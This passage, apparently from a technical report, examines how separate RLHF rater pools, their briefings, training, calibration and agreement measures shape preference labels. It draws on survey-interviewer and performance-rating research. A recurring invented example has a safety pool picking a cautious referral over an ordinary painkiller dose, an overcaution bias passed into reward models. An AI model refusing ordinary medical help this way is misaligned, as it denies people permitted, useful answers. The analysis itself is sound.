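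Field surveys rarely assign cases to interviewers at random, because interviewers would have to travel everywhere. European Social Survey figures in *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* show how closely interviewers and places overlap. In three quarters of the countries, interviewers worked in an average of 1.256 regions or fewer. Statistical models can partly separate the effect of the interviewer from that of the region, but an analysis that ignores how cases were assigned can make the interviewer effect look misleadingly large. *The anchoring method* demonstrates this by reordering a random sample so that neighbouring answers look alike.

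Rating work has no travel costs, so software can send any pair of responses to any rater who reads the language and knows the subject. Developers don't always use this freedom. HelpSteer3's two vendors, for example, were given different kinds of prompts.

Assigning pairs to the pools at random would let a developer find out whether the pools judge differently, but not why. To isolate the effect of the briefing, the developer would also have to assign raters to briefings at random, as researchers do with interviewers in training experiments.

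### Why more raters can't remove a shared error

The design effect measures variance, the scatter that comes from individual differences, but not bias, which is error that stays in the average however many people contribute. Interviewers who each misread a question in their own way add variance, and their errors may partly cancel over a large enough group. But if the misreading is in the training manual, every interviewer repeats it, and hiring more interviewers doesn't reduce the error.

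Suppose a properly briefed safety pool would choose the cautious response on only 10% of questions about ordinary medicines, but the actual pool chooses it on 80%. The developer now spreads the same 10,000 labels over 200 raters, 50 each. With a rho of 0.02, the standard error falls from 1.3 points to about 0.6, but the pool's average is still 70 points above what the developer wanted.

Researchers can't detect this error with rho if they calculate it within the pool. If all the safety raters had the same tendency to choose caution, rho would be 0 and the design effect 1, the best possible result. On the original painkiller pair, 90% of the helpfulness raters and 20% of the safety raters choose X. If each pool counts as a single interviewer and supplies the same number of labels, about half of the variance lies between the pools, some 25 times the typical survey median. These are invented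 figures for one pair, and part of the gap may reflect the different questions the developer asked.

A developer with two pools can measure the gap between them on any set of shared items, but it can't learn much about how pools vary in general. Groves and Magilavy found that estimates of rho were unstable even with the 30 to 40 interviewers that most of their surveys used.

Survey researchers know more about variance than about bias, because measuring bias usually requires a true value, such as an official record of what the respondent did. An AI developer may find bias easier to measure. If it wants raters to judge as it would, its own considered verdict on an item is by definition the true value. But it still has to think of checking the relevant items, such as those about medicines.

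### What training changes

Although much depends on interviewer training, Olson and colleagues write that survey organisations often make decisions about it with little or no evidence that it works. They also say that the standard training materials had barely changed since the American survey researchers Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione published a manual in 1990. By their account, even the basic rule about reading questions word for word is poorly translated into exercises.

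Fowler and Mangione ran some of the best-known experiments, varying how long interviewers trained and how closely supervisors followed their work. They presented results at a 1982 conference whose proceedings appeared as the National Center for Health Services Research's *Health Survey Research Methods* (1984). Reviewers count their work among the studies that found large benefits from training. Other researchers found small benefits or none distinguishable from chance, and *How Training Affects Interviewer Performance Over Time*, a field experiment in a national survey, describes the earlier findings as mixed. Mixed results are unsurprising because the training programmes differ so much in content.

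Daikeler and Bosnjak (2020), in *How to Conduct Effective Interviewer Training*, combined the experimental results of 14 studies in a meta-analysis. Training improved data quality overall: more people took part, and their answers contained fewer errors. Longer training had a small but statistically significant effect on response rates, and the teaching method also mattered. However, according to Olson and colleagues, many of the studies were about avoiding refusals, and few tested how well training teaches interviewers to ask questions. Asking questions is closer to a rater's work than avoiding refusals is, so the average benefit is a poor guide to what rater training would achieve.

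These experiments also differ from the painkiller case in that they mostly compare more training with less, or better teaching with worse, whereas two rater pools may each have had excellent training in rules that conflict. The closest survey evidence comes from a dispute about whether interviewers should be allowed to explain questions. Strict standardisation forbids explanations so that everyone hears the same words. Its critics reply that the same words mean different things to different respondents. For example, someone asked how many hours they worked last week may wonder whether to count a lunch meeting, and a standardised interviewer can only repeat the question or tell them to use their own judgement.

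In *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, Conrad and Schober had professional interviewers ask questions from three large government surveys in a laboratory, using either the strict method or a flexible one. According to West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, several studies have since shown that flexible interviewing reduces bias in the answers to complex questions. But interviewers who explain things in their own words may differ more from one another, which would raise rho.

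Most important for rater pools, interviewers used the same questionnaire under two methods, both defensible and properly taught, and still got systematically different answers to complex questions. The strict method produced more uniform wording but a larger bias, so an organisation can make its interviewers more consistent while making its data worse. An AI developer might do the same by forbidding raters to ask what "harmful" means.

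Comparisons between organisations are more realistic than laboratory experiments but harder to interpret. Pollsters use the term "house effect" for a stable difference between the results of organisations that measure the same thing. Olson and colleagues say that training, monitoring and feedback vary widely between organisations that all describe their interviewing as standardised. Alcser and colleagues describe an experiment in which the Chinese General Social Survey used interviewers from universities, government organisations and survey firms. The research team trusted the university students most, partly because it found them easier to supervise. This experiment compares the quality of the interviewers' work and doesn't give the size of any difference in the answers.

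A shared questionnaire or protocol doesn't guarantee comparable data, and even physical measurements can depend on who takes them. Three studies of ageing set out to collect comparable data on health. Two trained their interviewers to measure walking speed and grip strength during the interview, while the third used nurses at a separate appointment. The interviewers' measurements varied more than the nurses'. The studies covered different populations, and people who keep an appointment may differ from people who are measured at home, so the difference can't all be attributed to training.

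Interviewers' earlier training can also interfere with new training. Alcser and colleagues use the term "veteran effects" for the habits that experienced interviewers bring from earlier studies, and they suggest that recruiting beginners may be better when a project's rules are unusual. Rating vendors serve several developers, so a safety rater may well have learned caution from a previous client. If so, two pools could behave differently under identical briefings because of their earlier training.

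### Are raters more like interviewers or respondents?

*Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), which argues for using survey methods in AI training, compares labelling mainly to a web survey. A web survey has no interviewer. The rater reads a question on a screen and chooses an answer, so on this view the rater is the respondent.

Survey researchers divide answering into understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement and matching it to one of the available options. A safety rater could go wrong at any of these steps, for instance by taking "harmful" to include anything that might worry a doctor. Tired or bored respondents also take shortcuts, such as choosing the first acceptable option. Eckman and colleagues report that respondents tend not to read instructions or open definitions, especially when they believe they already understand the concept. Most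 people believe they understand "harmful", so adding a sentence about medicines to page 30 of the safety briefing might change very little.

When a survey question lists only common examples, respondents tend to leave out less common items. Eckman and colleagues note that labellers, too, sometimes rely too heavily on the examples in their guidelines. If a safety briefing's examples of acceptable advice are all about cooking or travel, its raters may not think of advice on a painkiller dose as acceptable too.

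Raters are more like interviewers than respondents in how their data is structured. A respondent typically answers a questionnaire once, mostly about themselves. A rater is paid to judge hundreds of things that other people or machines have written, and works under training and supervision. The design effect is relevant because a rater's habits recur from item to item, just as an interviewer's recur from household to household. But an interviewer can only influence an answer that someone else gives, while a rater decides the answer alone, so typical values of rho from surveys could be too low for raters.

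Survey researchers who teach AI developers now draw this parallel. In a course for pollsters, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) put "annotator effects" where the standard list of survey errors has interviewer effects. They say raters commonly get a PDF of instructions and start production work immediately, with no feedback or chance to ask questions. They prefer to update the instructions as raters report ambiguities, and to test raters on items with known answers before they start. This is sensible advice for one pool, but a developer with two would also need to make sure the two sets of instructions change together.

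Eckman, Plank and Kreuter stress that surveys estimate something about a population, while developers use labels to teach a model patterns that it can apply to new cases. They also point out that survey researchers want to preserve the differences between respondents, whereas developers may want to reduce the influence of their labellers' characteristics. The painkiller developer has a policy and wants raters to apply it, so its goal is closer to that of someone training interviewers.

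### A hypothesis about shared working conditions

Everyone in a pool shares a briefing, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that they could also share working conditions that affect their preferences. It proposes that raters under sustained stress, for example from reading about violence or self-harm, may begin to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. If many raters work for the same vendor on similar material, their preferences could shift together. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis, but nobody has yet shown that the effect occurs.

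Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk separate bias from variance, as the survey formulas do. Suppose stress affects 20% of the labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response in them. The average shifts by 3 points, from 50% to 53%, whether or not the raters' errors are correlated. Correlation affects how precise that average is. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, each gives one label, and rho is 0.1, their labels count as only about 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose that rho for illustration, since nobody has directly measured it among raters who supply preference data.

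A shift from 50% to 53% changes the Bradley–Terry margin by only 0.12, but training can enlarge the effect. With the penalty strength b at 0.1, as in the earlier painkiller calculation, the odds in favour of the comforting response would more than triple. The usual agreement checks would not detect the shift, just as they do not detect a gap in a shared briefing.

The evidence for the starting assumption is indirect. Researchers and journalists have documented severe strain among content moderators and people who label dangerous material, but they have much less evidence about raters who compare chatbot responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this, and also that companies may deliberately train their models to sound warm. Their most direct prediction is that raters prefer validating responses more strongly as they see more distressing content, but only someone with a company's internal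 records could test it.

They would count stable preferences over time as evidence against the hypothesis, once researchers had allowed for changes in topics, models and rating rules. Researchers need to allow for rating rules because a new line in the briefing could also shift a whole pool's preferences at once. Without a dated record of what the raters were told, an investigator could easily mistake a change of instructions for a change in the raters' state of mind.

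## Teaching raters a common standard

Judgements cannot be scripted the way interviews can, so psychologists who study how managers rate their staff have looked for ways to make raters judge by the same standard. Frame-of-reference training, the method with the best evidence, teaches the standard through definitions, graded examples, practice and feedback. Many AI projects use a shorter procedure with the same aim, usually called calibration. Both methods can bring a group of raters closer to their trainer's standard, but they help a developer with two pools only if both trainers hold the same standard.

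### Why error training gave way to standards

Gorman (2008), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy*, traces rater training to a 1948 report on American army officers, whose ratings of their soldiers improved after they were taught the categories of the army's scale. Researchers also tried redesigning the rating forms, but the format made little difference, so they turned their attention to the raters.

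One common approach was error training, in which the trainer described typical mistakes and told raters to avoid them. These mistakes included leniency (scoring everybody too generously), halo (letting one overall impression decide every score), and central tendency (staying near the middle of the scale). Trained raters did show less leniency and halo, but Gorman reports that their ratings also became less accurate. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, attributes this to biased response sets, which are habits of answering that don't depend on what is being rated. For example, a manager who has learned that high scores look lenient can give fewer of them, even to people who deserve them.

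A developer could make the same mistake with the safety pool. If it told those raters that they were overcautious without saying that the problem was with medicines, they might choose the cautious response less often on every subject, including subjects where the developer wanted caution.

In 1981 the psychologists John Bernardin and Ronald Buckley proposed teaching raters what good and bad performance look like instead. Stamoulis reports that they expected raters with idiosyncratic standards to benefit most. An experiment with 108 randomly assigned raters compared error training with accuracy training, which is closely related to their method. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient, while error training reduced only halo. Raters who received both were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training, so the warnings about errors seem to have reduced its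 benefit.

### A training session, step by step

A common version of the training lasts about 45 minutes and prepares people to rate candidates for management jobs. The trainer hands out the rating scales and reads aloud the definition of each dimension, such as decisiveness or interpersonal sensitivity, and the descriptions of points on its scale. The trainer then discusses behaviour at different levels. For example, a manager might earn credit on leadership for stating the purpose of a meeting and asking the employee for their view.

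Next, the trainees watch a video of a candidate who does well on some dimensions and badly on others. A rater who relies on one general impression will score some of these dimensions wrongly. Everyone rates the candidate, and the group discusses the scores, which are displayed on a whiteboard. Finally, the trainer gives the target score for each dimension and explains it.

A session for the safety pool could follow the same steps. The trainer would define harm, show responses at several levels of risk, and ask the raters to choose the better response in each of several pairs, including X and Y. After the discussion, the trainer would tell them that the developer prefers X because an ordinary dose with warnings isn't harmful. If none of the practice items involved a medicine, the raters would have to apply what they had learned about other subjects to medicines.

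### How well the training works

Researchers usually measure a rater's accuracy by how close their scores are to experts' scores. They often report the benefit of training as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined the results of earlier studies of four kinds of training. Gorman gives its average d for frame-of-reference training as 0.83, compared with control groups or no training. If accuracy follows a bell curve, this means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones.

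Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, repeated the exercise with more than four times as many studies and again found that the training works. But it doesn't improve every kind of accuracy equally. A rater can misjudge the overall level of the scores, or which candidate is better at what. The largest gains were in how accurately raters reported behaviour and in the psychologist Walter Borman's measure of whether a rater's scores rise and fall with the experts' scores from one candidate to the next.

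This is encouraging for preference labels. Severity, a rater's stable tendency to judge more harshly than others, distorts scores but cancels out in comparisons if it applies equally to every response. A rater who marks every response one point too low still picks the better one in each pair. The safety pool's harshness doesn't cancel out, because it applies to X but not to Y. It causes an error about which response is better, and Borman's measure comes closer to capturing that kind of error.

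A trainee might score well by copying the trainer's examples without sharing the trainer's idea of good work. Gorman tested this by comparing schemas, the mental structures people use to organise what they know about a subject. After training, raters' schemas were closer to an expert's than a control group's were, and raters with more accurate schemas gave more accurate ratings. In the published version, *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* (Gorman and Rentsch, 2009), raters' schemas helped to predict their accuracy even after allowing for what they could state about the material. Raters evidently adopted some of the trainer's view of performance, and they would presumably apply it to cases the trainer never discussed. If so, a difference between two courses could affect ratings well beyond the practice items.

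Gorman and Rentsch's data later became part of a pooled analysis of four experiments with 471 students at three American universities. Each student watched one video of a weaker candidate and one of a stronger candidate. The researchers then divided the variation in the scores by source:

| Source of variation in scores | Trained raters | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger or weaker candidate | 54.6% | 33.5% |
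| Raters differing over how far apart the candidates were | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| University where the session took place | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Unexplained remainder | 25.9% | 39.3% |

Trained raters' scores depended more on the candidate and less on the rater than untrained raters' scores did. Most of the difference came from the weaker candidate, whom untrained raters scored more generously; both groups scored the stronger candidate about the same. But there was only one candidate at each level, so something else about the two people on the tapes could have contributed. The control group also had no practice video.

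The very small figure for universities is the most relevant one for rater pools. Different trainers ran the sessions in different parts of the country, yet their raters learned much the same standard. The trainers all used the same written procedure, so the result suggests that separate pools can learn to judge alike if they share a briefing. It does not show how much their judgments would differ if they were briefed differently.

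Researchers disagree about which part of the training improves ratings. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) tested the parts separately and used a more demanding control group than earlier studies. Repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback on those ratings increased the gain. Explaining the standard made raters agree more with one another, but their ratings were no closer to the expert scores than the control group's. By contrast, in an experiment where 99 students did zero, one or three practice rounds, frame-of-reference training gave the most accurate ratings on several measures, and extra practice with feedback didn't help.

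The two results are hard to reconcile, though McCusker and Hauenstein's stricter comparison makes their result somewhat more convincing. If much of the benefit of training comes from practice with feedback, the raters Eckman and colleagues describe miss the most useful part, because they get a PDF and go straight to production.

### Accuracy by whose standard?

All these studies measure accuracy against scores that somebody chose. In the pooled experiments, three graduate students with about three years' experience each rated the videos separately, then met to agree on final scores. They gave the weaker candidate 2.7 out of 5 on most dimensions. A panel with a different idea of leadership might have chosen 3.5, and the same trained raters would then have looked less accurate. Critics have long pointed out that experts disagree and that studies define the "true" score in different ways.

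A developer can choose its own standard too, but two trainers who choose separately can teach conflicting ones. Suppose the helpfulness pool's trainer uses a practice question about a medicine and tells the group that the right answer is the response that gives the dose. The safety pool's trainer, whose notes don't cover medicines, uses a similar question and tells the group that the referral to a pharmacist is better. Both trainers could report a large gain in accuracy, but the better each group learned its lesson, the more often the two would disagree on questions about medicines.

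This kind of training would also change the cause of the disagreement. Before the session, the safety raters were guessing, and one in five sided with the developer. Afterwards they would have a rule, a worked example and a trainer's reason for choosing Y, and they would confidently explain their choice to any developer who asked.

### Calibration before and during the work

Rater calibration means checking and aligning how raters apply a scale, before and during the main work. Examination boards depend on it because thousands of essays may be divided among many raters. Raters typically practise on essays that already have agreed scores, and supervisors later mix more of these in with the ordinary ones as hidden checks. AI developers use "gold" labels in the same way. Wendler, Leusner and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback*, asked raters at Educational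 Testing Service, the company behind the TOEFL English test, about the feedback they received during training and scoring.

Feedback is harder to provide once raters begin the real work. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, observes that examination raters rarely learn straight away whether a score was right, because preparing the feedback takes too much effort. He proposes that software select some responses and use them to give raters immediate feedback. A preference-labelling system could do something similar with pairs for which the developer had already chosen the better response.

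In AI research, calibration often means one round of practice and one meeting. The procedure in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of how well language models give advice, is typical. Two raters separately score the same ten responses on scales from 0 to 3. They then discuss any scores that differ by two points or more, agree on how to handle recurring ambiguities, and look for systematic biases, such as one rater always scoring a dimension too low. Skipping one-point differences is a sensible way to save time, but two raters who differ by one point on each of two responses could still disagree about which response is better.

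Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, calibrated raters against an expert standard and recorded each rater's results. Seven psychology trainees each made some 400 decisions about chatbots' replies in mental-health conversations, attended a workshop about their disagreements, and then did a second round. Three experts had written the rating scheme and supplied the correct answers. Six trainees moved closer to those answers, by between 0.8 and 7.8 percentage points. One of the largest gains took a rater from 68.3% to 76.1%.

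The seventh trainee's score fell from 69.9% to 69.0%, and the researchers dropped this person from the panel. They report an average gain of 4.6 points for the six who stayed. With the seventh included, the average gain is 3.8 points, a modest improvement for a workshop. The two rounds also used different conversations, so some of the gain could come from easier material. Because the experts who wrote the scheme also decided the correct answers, the gain measures how well the trainees learned those experts' standard.

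Other projects report larger changes in how often raters agree. For *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators classified the results of tracing language models' mistakes to their causes. On a set of programming problems, they agreed on 47.4% of cases before discussing the categories and 88.2% afterwards. Agreement about the type of failure rose from 58.3% to 83.3%. The samples were small. The 47.4% came from only 19 cases, and the researchers put its plausible range at 27% to 68%, but the ranges before and after the discussion don't overlap.

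Rewriting the instructions can help too. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) asked three experts to judge AI responses about images. In pilot rounds, some annotators had marked responses down over details that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The new instructions told them to look for major errors and omissions. All three experts then agreed 75% of the time on whether a response was correct, up from 61%, and their agreement on which of two responses was better rose from 63% to 75%.

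Agreement improved here partly because the raters were now answering a different question. Under the new instructions, a response with a minor mistake counted as correct, as the researchers intended. A second pool still using the old instructions would have marked such responses down, and both pools would have had defensible reasons for their ratings.

Agreement rose after calibration, but none of these projects compared its calibrated raters with a similar group that only practiced more, so the figures don't show how much of the rise calibration caused. This may not matter to a developer as long as the raters improve. Each project also compared its raters only with their colleagues or its own experts, never with another pool.

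### What an agreement figure measures

The simplest figure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can be misleading when one answer is much more common. If two raters each say "harmless" to 90% of responses at random, they will agree 82% of the time without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way as the earlier rescaling of the summary raters' agreement:

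kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two random raters get a kappa of 0. Krippendorff's alpha uses a similar scale, but it can handle more than two raters and can treat a disagreement between ratings of 4 and 5 as less serious than one between 1 and 5. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), alpha rose from 0.70 in one round of rating summaries to 0.86 in the next. Fuller guidelines helped raters agree on what information was important.

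Agreement measures that correct for chance can make the same labels look fairly poor or fairly good. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes two annotators who judged 120 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks. On one yes-or-no question, their raw agreement rose from 65.0% to 74.2% after recalibration, yet kappa was only 0.306. Both annotators said "yes" at least 69% of the time, and kappa's formula implies a chance agreement of about 63%. Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance is less sensitive to lopsided answers, was 0.595. The researchers had chosen to report AC1 before the study began, and they did not add rounds to improve the result.

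Pairwise preferences mostly avoid this problem. If the software randomizes the order of the two responses, each side should win about half the time, so chance agreement is near 50% and the two coefficients give similar results. The coefficients diverge on yes-or-no flags for harm and on scores that cluster at one end of a scale.

In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), three contractors for the software company Salesforce rated 209 recordings of a voice assistant from 1 to 5 after a calibration meeting. Most of the average scores were above 4, and alpha ranged from −0.15 to 0.08, which is close to no agreement beyond chance. Sayyad and colleagues argue that alpha was low because the scores were bunched near the top of the scale, not because the raters really disagreed.

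That can only be part of the explanation. On speech clarity, one rater averaged 3.74 and another 4.85. On audio clarity, the averages were 3.66 and 4.78. These are large differences in severity among people who had all attended the same meeting. The researchers cite high agreement in their favour, but they measured it between an AI judge's scores and the average of the three people's scores, so it doesn't show that the people agreed with each other. A developer who looked only at a coefficient, or only at raw agreement, could miss a gap that is obvious from each rater's average.

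### Drift and newcomers

Raters can also move away from a standard after learning it, which researchers call rater drift. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training* reports on trainees who rated the performance of crews. Several trainees judged particular crews inconsistently, and the paper raises the question of how consistent they would remain after training. Sayyad and colleagues name fatigue, mood and changing interpretations of the rubric as likely causes of drift in work that lasts weeks, though they didn't measure drift.

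If a pool's raters settle doubtful cases among themselves, their shared standard can drift while they keep agreeing with each other. The developer can detect this with check items whose ratings it decided at the start, as long as it hasn't changed its own mind since. Two pools that begin with the same briefing could drift apart in the same way, even if the briefing stays the same.

Fatigue doesn't affect an AI grader's standard, but switching to a new model can change it suddenly. When Sayyad and colleagues switched from another Gemini model to Gemini 3.1 Pro and kept the same prompts, the new model scored several qualities markedly lower than the human raters did, though it still ranked the recordings about as well. They recommend checking the scores again after every change of model.

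New raters can bring a different standard into a pool that has already settled on one. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators judged whether online comments expressed stigma. Agreement fell to 39% in the third round, when a new annotator joined. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the two returning annotators saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The gap may reflect the returning pair's greater experience with the task, or they may have been less sensitive to stigma, and a single newcomer isn't enough to tell. Further discussion led the researchers to revise the guidelines, which suggests that at least some of the disagreement was about what the guidelines meant.

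### When both pools are well trained

Some invented numbers show how training can widen the gap between pools. Suppose two pools' standards give the same verdict on 70 of 100 pairs and opposite verdicts on the other 30, including the painkiller pair. At first each rater follows their pool's standard 80% of the time and departs from it at random otherwise. Two raters from the same pool agree when both follow the standard or both depart from it:

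0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

Raters from different pools also agree 68% of the time on the 70 pairs where the standards match. On the 30 opposed pairs, they agree only if exactly one of them departs from their own standard, which happens 32% of the time. Over all 100 pairs, agreement between the pools is 0.7 × 68% + 0.3 × 32%, or about 57%.

Now each pool gets excellent training, separately, and its raters follow their standard 95% of the time.

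| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Raters follow their pool's standard | 80% | 95% |
| Agreement within each pool | 68% | 90.5% |
| Agreement between pools, all pairs | 57% | 66% |
| Agreement between pools, 30 opposed pairs | 32% | 9.5% |
| Gap between within-pool and between-pool agreement | 11 points | 24 points |

Agreement between the pools has risen, because both make fewer random mistakes on the 70 pairs where their standards match. On the 30 opposed pairs, the mistakes were the only thing that ever made them agree, and training has removed most of them. In general, if s is the share of opposed pairs and p is how often raters follow their standard, the gap is:

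gap = s × (2p − 1)²

The gap between agreement within pools and agreement between them grows as raters become more reliable, up to the full 30 points when nobody makes a mistake. Kappa can be used to separate the effect of rater error from the effect of conflicting standards. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.81 within the pools and from about 0.14 to 0.32 between them. Kappa between pools stays at 40% of kappa within them because the ratio depends only on the share of pairs the two standards rank in opposite ways. Better training can change this ratio only by changing one of the standards.

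If the two pools never judge the same pairs, the developer sees only the 90.5%. It would reasonably conclude that the training had worked, which is true within each pool. Each reward model would also learn larger margins on the opposed pairs because its labels are more uniform. To find the 66%, the developer would have to send some pairs to both pools. These anchor items can also help it correct the difference statistically.

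The same pattern occurs in practice, although real raters don't err independently or equally often on every pair, as the example assumes. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026), experts judged whether pairs of Chinese government directives belonged to the same area of policy. The original annotators were loosely instructed to call a pair unrelated only if the subjects were clearly different. Two coders later labelled 119 of the pairs under a stricter rule, which required both directives to concern the same programme, regime or initiative. The coders agreed with each other on 88.2% of the pairs (kappa 0.730), but each agreed with the original labels on only about 43–45%, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

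If the original annotators were about as reliable as the later coders, the formula implies that the two rules gave opposite answers on more than half of these pairs. Chang and colleagues also attribute the difference to the change of rule rather than the coders' tastes, because both coders had independently become stricter to a similar degree. The pairs weren't a random sample of government policy, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the rules would conflict elsewhere.

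Chang and colleagues then built a course around the strict rule that included a written guide, 90 practice pairs with earlier verdicts and reasons, and a blind test of 30 pairs. The two new coders who took it agreed with each other on 83.3% of the test pairs, but one matched the original labels on only 50.0% and the other on 53.3%. The test was deliberately hard, with 16 pairs on which the rules were known to conflict. The published results cover only the period after training, so they can't show how much the course changed the coders' judgement.

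Calibration made the coders converge on the strict rule, but Chang and colleagues rightly conclude that it "does not by itself adjudicate the gate", meaning it doesn't settle where to draw the line between related and unrelated. The same applies to anyone who trains two pools. One coder has since relabelled 173 pairs under the strict rule, giving written reasons. The researchers publish those labels alongside the old ones but don't treat them as a replacement, because nobody has independently checked them.

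## Whether a change of briefing reaches the learned model

A stricter rule changed the coders' labels for Chinese directives, but models trained on the two sets of labels might differ less than the labels do, because training can average out random differences between raters. A few experiments have varied raters' instructions, training or questions and then examined the models trained on their labels. Some evidence now supports most of the steps between briefing and policy, although much of it comes from toy problems or AI graders.

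### Five layouts for the same task

In the largest of these experiments with people, *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research, to label 3,000 tweets. The labellers decided whether each tweet contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They all read the same tutorial, which included definitions and examples. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and collected three labels for each tweet in each layout.

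| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

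The highest and lowest shares are about 7 percentage points apart in both columns, even though everyone worked from the same definitions. People who saw both boxes on one screen may have ticked one and moved on, or they may have looked for a sharper distinction between the categories. People who went through their tweets twice may have been tired by the second pass. Kern and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations.

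They then trained BERT, a language model far smaller than those behind today's chatbots, separately on each layout's labels. They trained it ten times per layout, with different random starting points. The models learned from 2,250 of the tweets and made predictions about the other 750.

Krippendorff's alpha shows roughly how much of the difference between layouts survived training. For offensive language, the majority labels from the one-screen layout agreed with those from the other four layouts at 0.63 to 0.66, while those four agreed with one another at 0.70 to 0.74. The models' predictions agreed more closely than the labels. Models trained on the other four layouts agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but the one-screen model agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75. Training seems to have removed much of the scatter that comes from having only three labels per tweet, but not the effect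 of the one-screen layout. For hate speech, agreement rose from 0.48–0.60 in the labels to 0.75–0.84 in the predictions, where no layout stood out.

Kern and colleagues found that models were no better at predicting labels from their own layout, as they should have been if each layout had led models to learn a different standard. The models trained on one-screen labels were the worst at predicting offensive language in every layout, including their own. On labels from all five layouts together, their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without offensive language, was 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. This looks more like poorer training data than a different idea of what is offensive.

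Each group used a different layout, so the experiment can't show how much the models would differ if only the labellers changed. It also varied the layout rather than the labellers' training, and its models learned yes-or-no labels rather than preferences. Even so, the result suggests that a developer who gives two vendors identical guidelines might not get comparable labels if one vendor's software presents the questions about helpfulness and harm together and the other's presents them separately.

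### Examples that people copy

Instructions usually include examples, and people imitate them. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 language-understanding datasets with questions written by paid workers. On average, about 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one simple pattern of words, and about 60% of the workers' questions did too. In one reading test, the workers exaggerated the pattern they were shown, asking for somebody's name in 57% of the training questions, compared with 36% of the examples.

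The pattern might just be the natural way to ask such questions, so the researchers collected questions from ten graduate students, using instructions with and without examples. Among questions about the duration of events, 38% used "How long" when the instructions had no examples and 68% when they did. For the reading test, the share using "What is the name" rose from 8% to 32%. Both increases are large, though the sample was small.

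The researchers also tested how narrow data affects a model, using seven of the datasets. Small models trained only on questions with the common pattern averaged 55.9 out of 100 on new questions with that pattern and 42.2 on questions without it. Adding the rest of the training questions raised the second score to 52.4 and hardly changed the first. Larger models trained only on the common pattern had a smaller gap, 54.5 against 50.0.

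Narrow examples in a safety briefing could affect a reward model in a similar way, but the analogy is loose. Parmar and colleagues studied people who wrote questions, whereas raters choose between two finished responses and so can't copy an example's wording. They might instead adopt the reasons given in the examples.

### Training people to judge by opposite rules

The experiment that comes closest to two well-trained pools with conflicting rules used a simple computer game in which a van drives around a grid of streets. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people learn these values by playing, then compare pairs of paths, usually three moves long, that began in the same place.

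One group learned to prefer the path with more accumulated reward, meaning the higher score so far. Another learned to prefer the path with less regret, meaning the one that stayed closer to the best possible play. Regret is the best final score available at the start of the path minus the best final score still available when it ends.

An invented pair of paths shows how the rules can conflict. The van starts five moves from the destination, so the best possible final score is 50 − 5 = 45. Path A goes three moves towards the destination, while Path B goes three moves the other way and ends on a coin.

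| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Score so far | −3 | −3 + 1 = −2 |
| Moves still needed | 2 | 8 |
| Best final score still available | −3 − 2 + 50 = 45 | −2 − 8 + 50 = 40 |
| Regret | 45 − 45 = 0 | 45 − 40 = 5 |

Accumulated reward favours B by 1 point, and regret favours A by 5. The researchers put these differences into the same logistic curve as the Bradley–Terry model. Without rescaling, people who follow accumulated reward should choose B about 73% of the time, and people who follow regret should choose A more than 99% of the time.

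Trainees first learned to calculate the quantity their rule required. They judged six practice pairs without guidance, studied a worked example of the rule, and judged six more pairs with feedback. They then learned what to disregard when choosing. The accumulated-reward group, for instance, had to ignore whether the van looked likely to score well later. Finally, they judged another six pairs with feedback. Both groups practised on the same pairs, so they were taught different answers where the rules conflicted.

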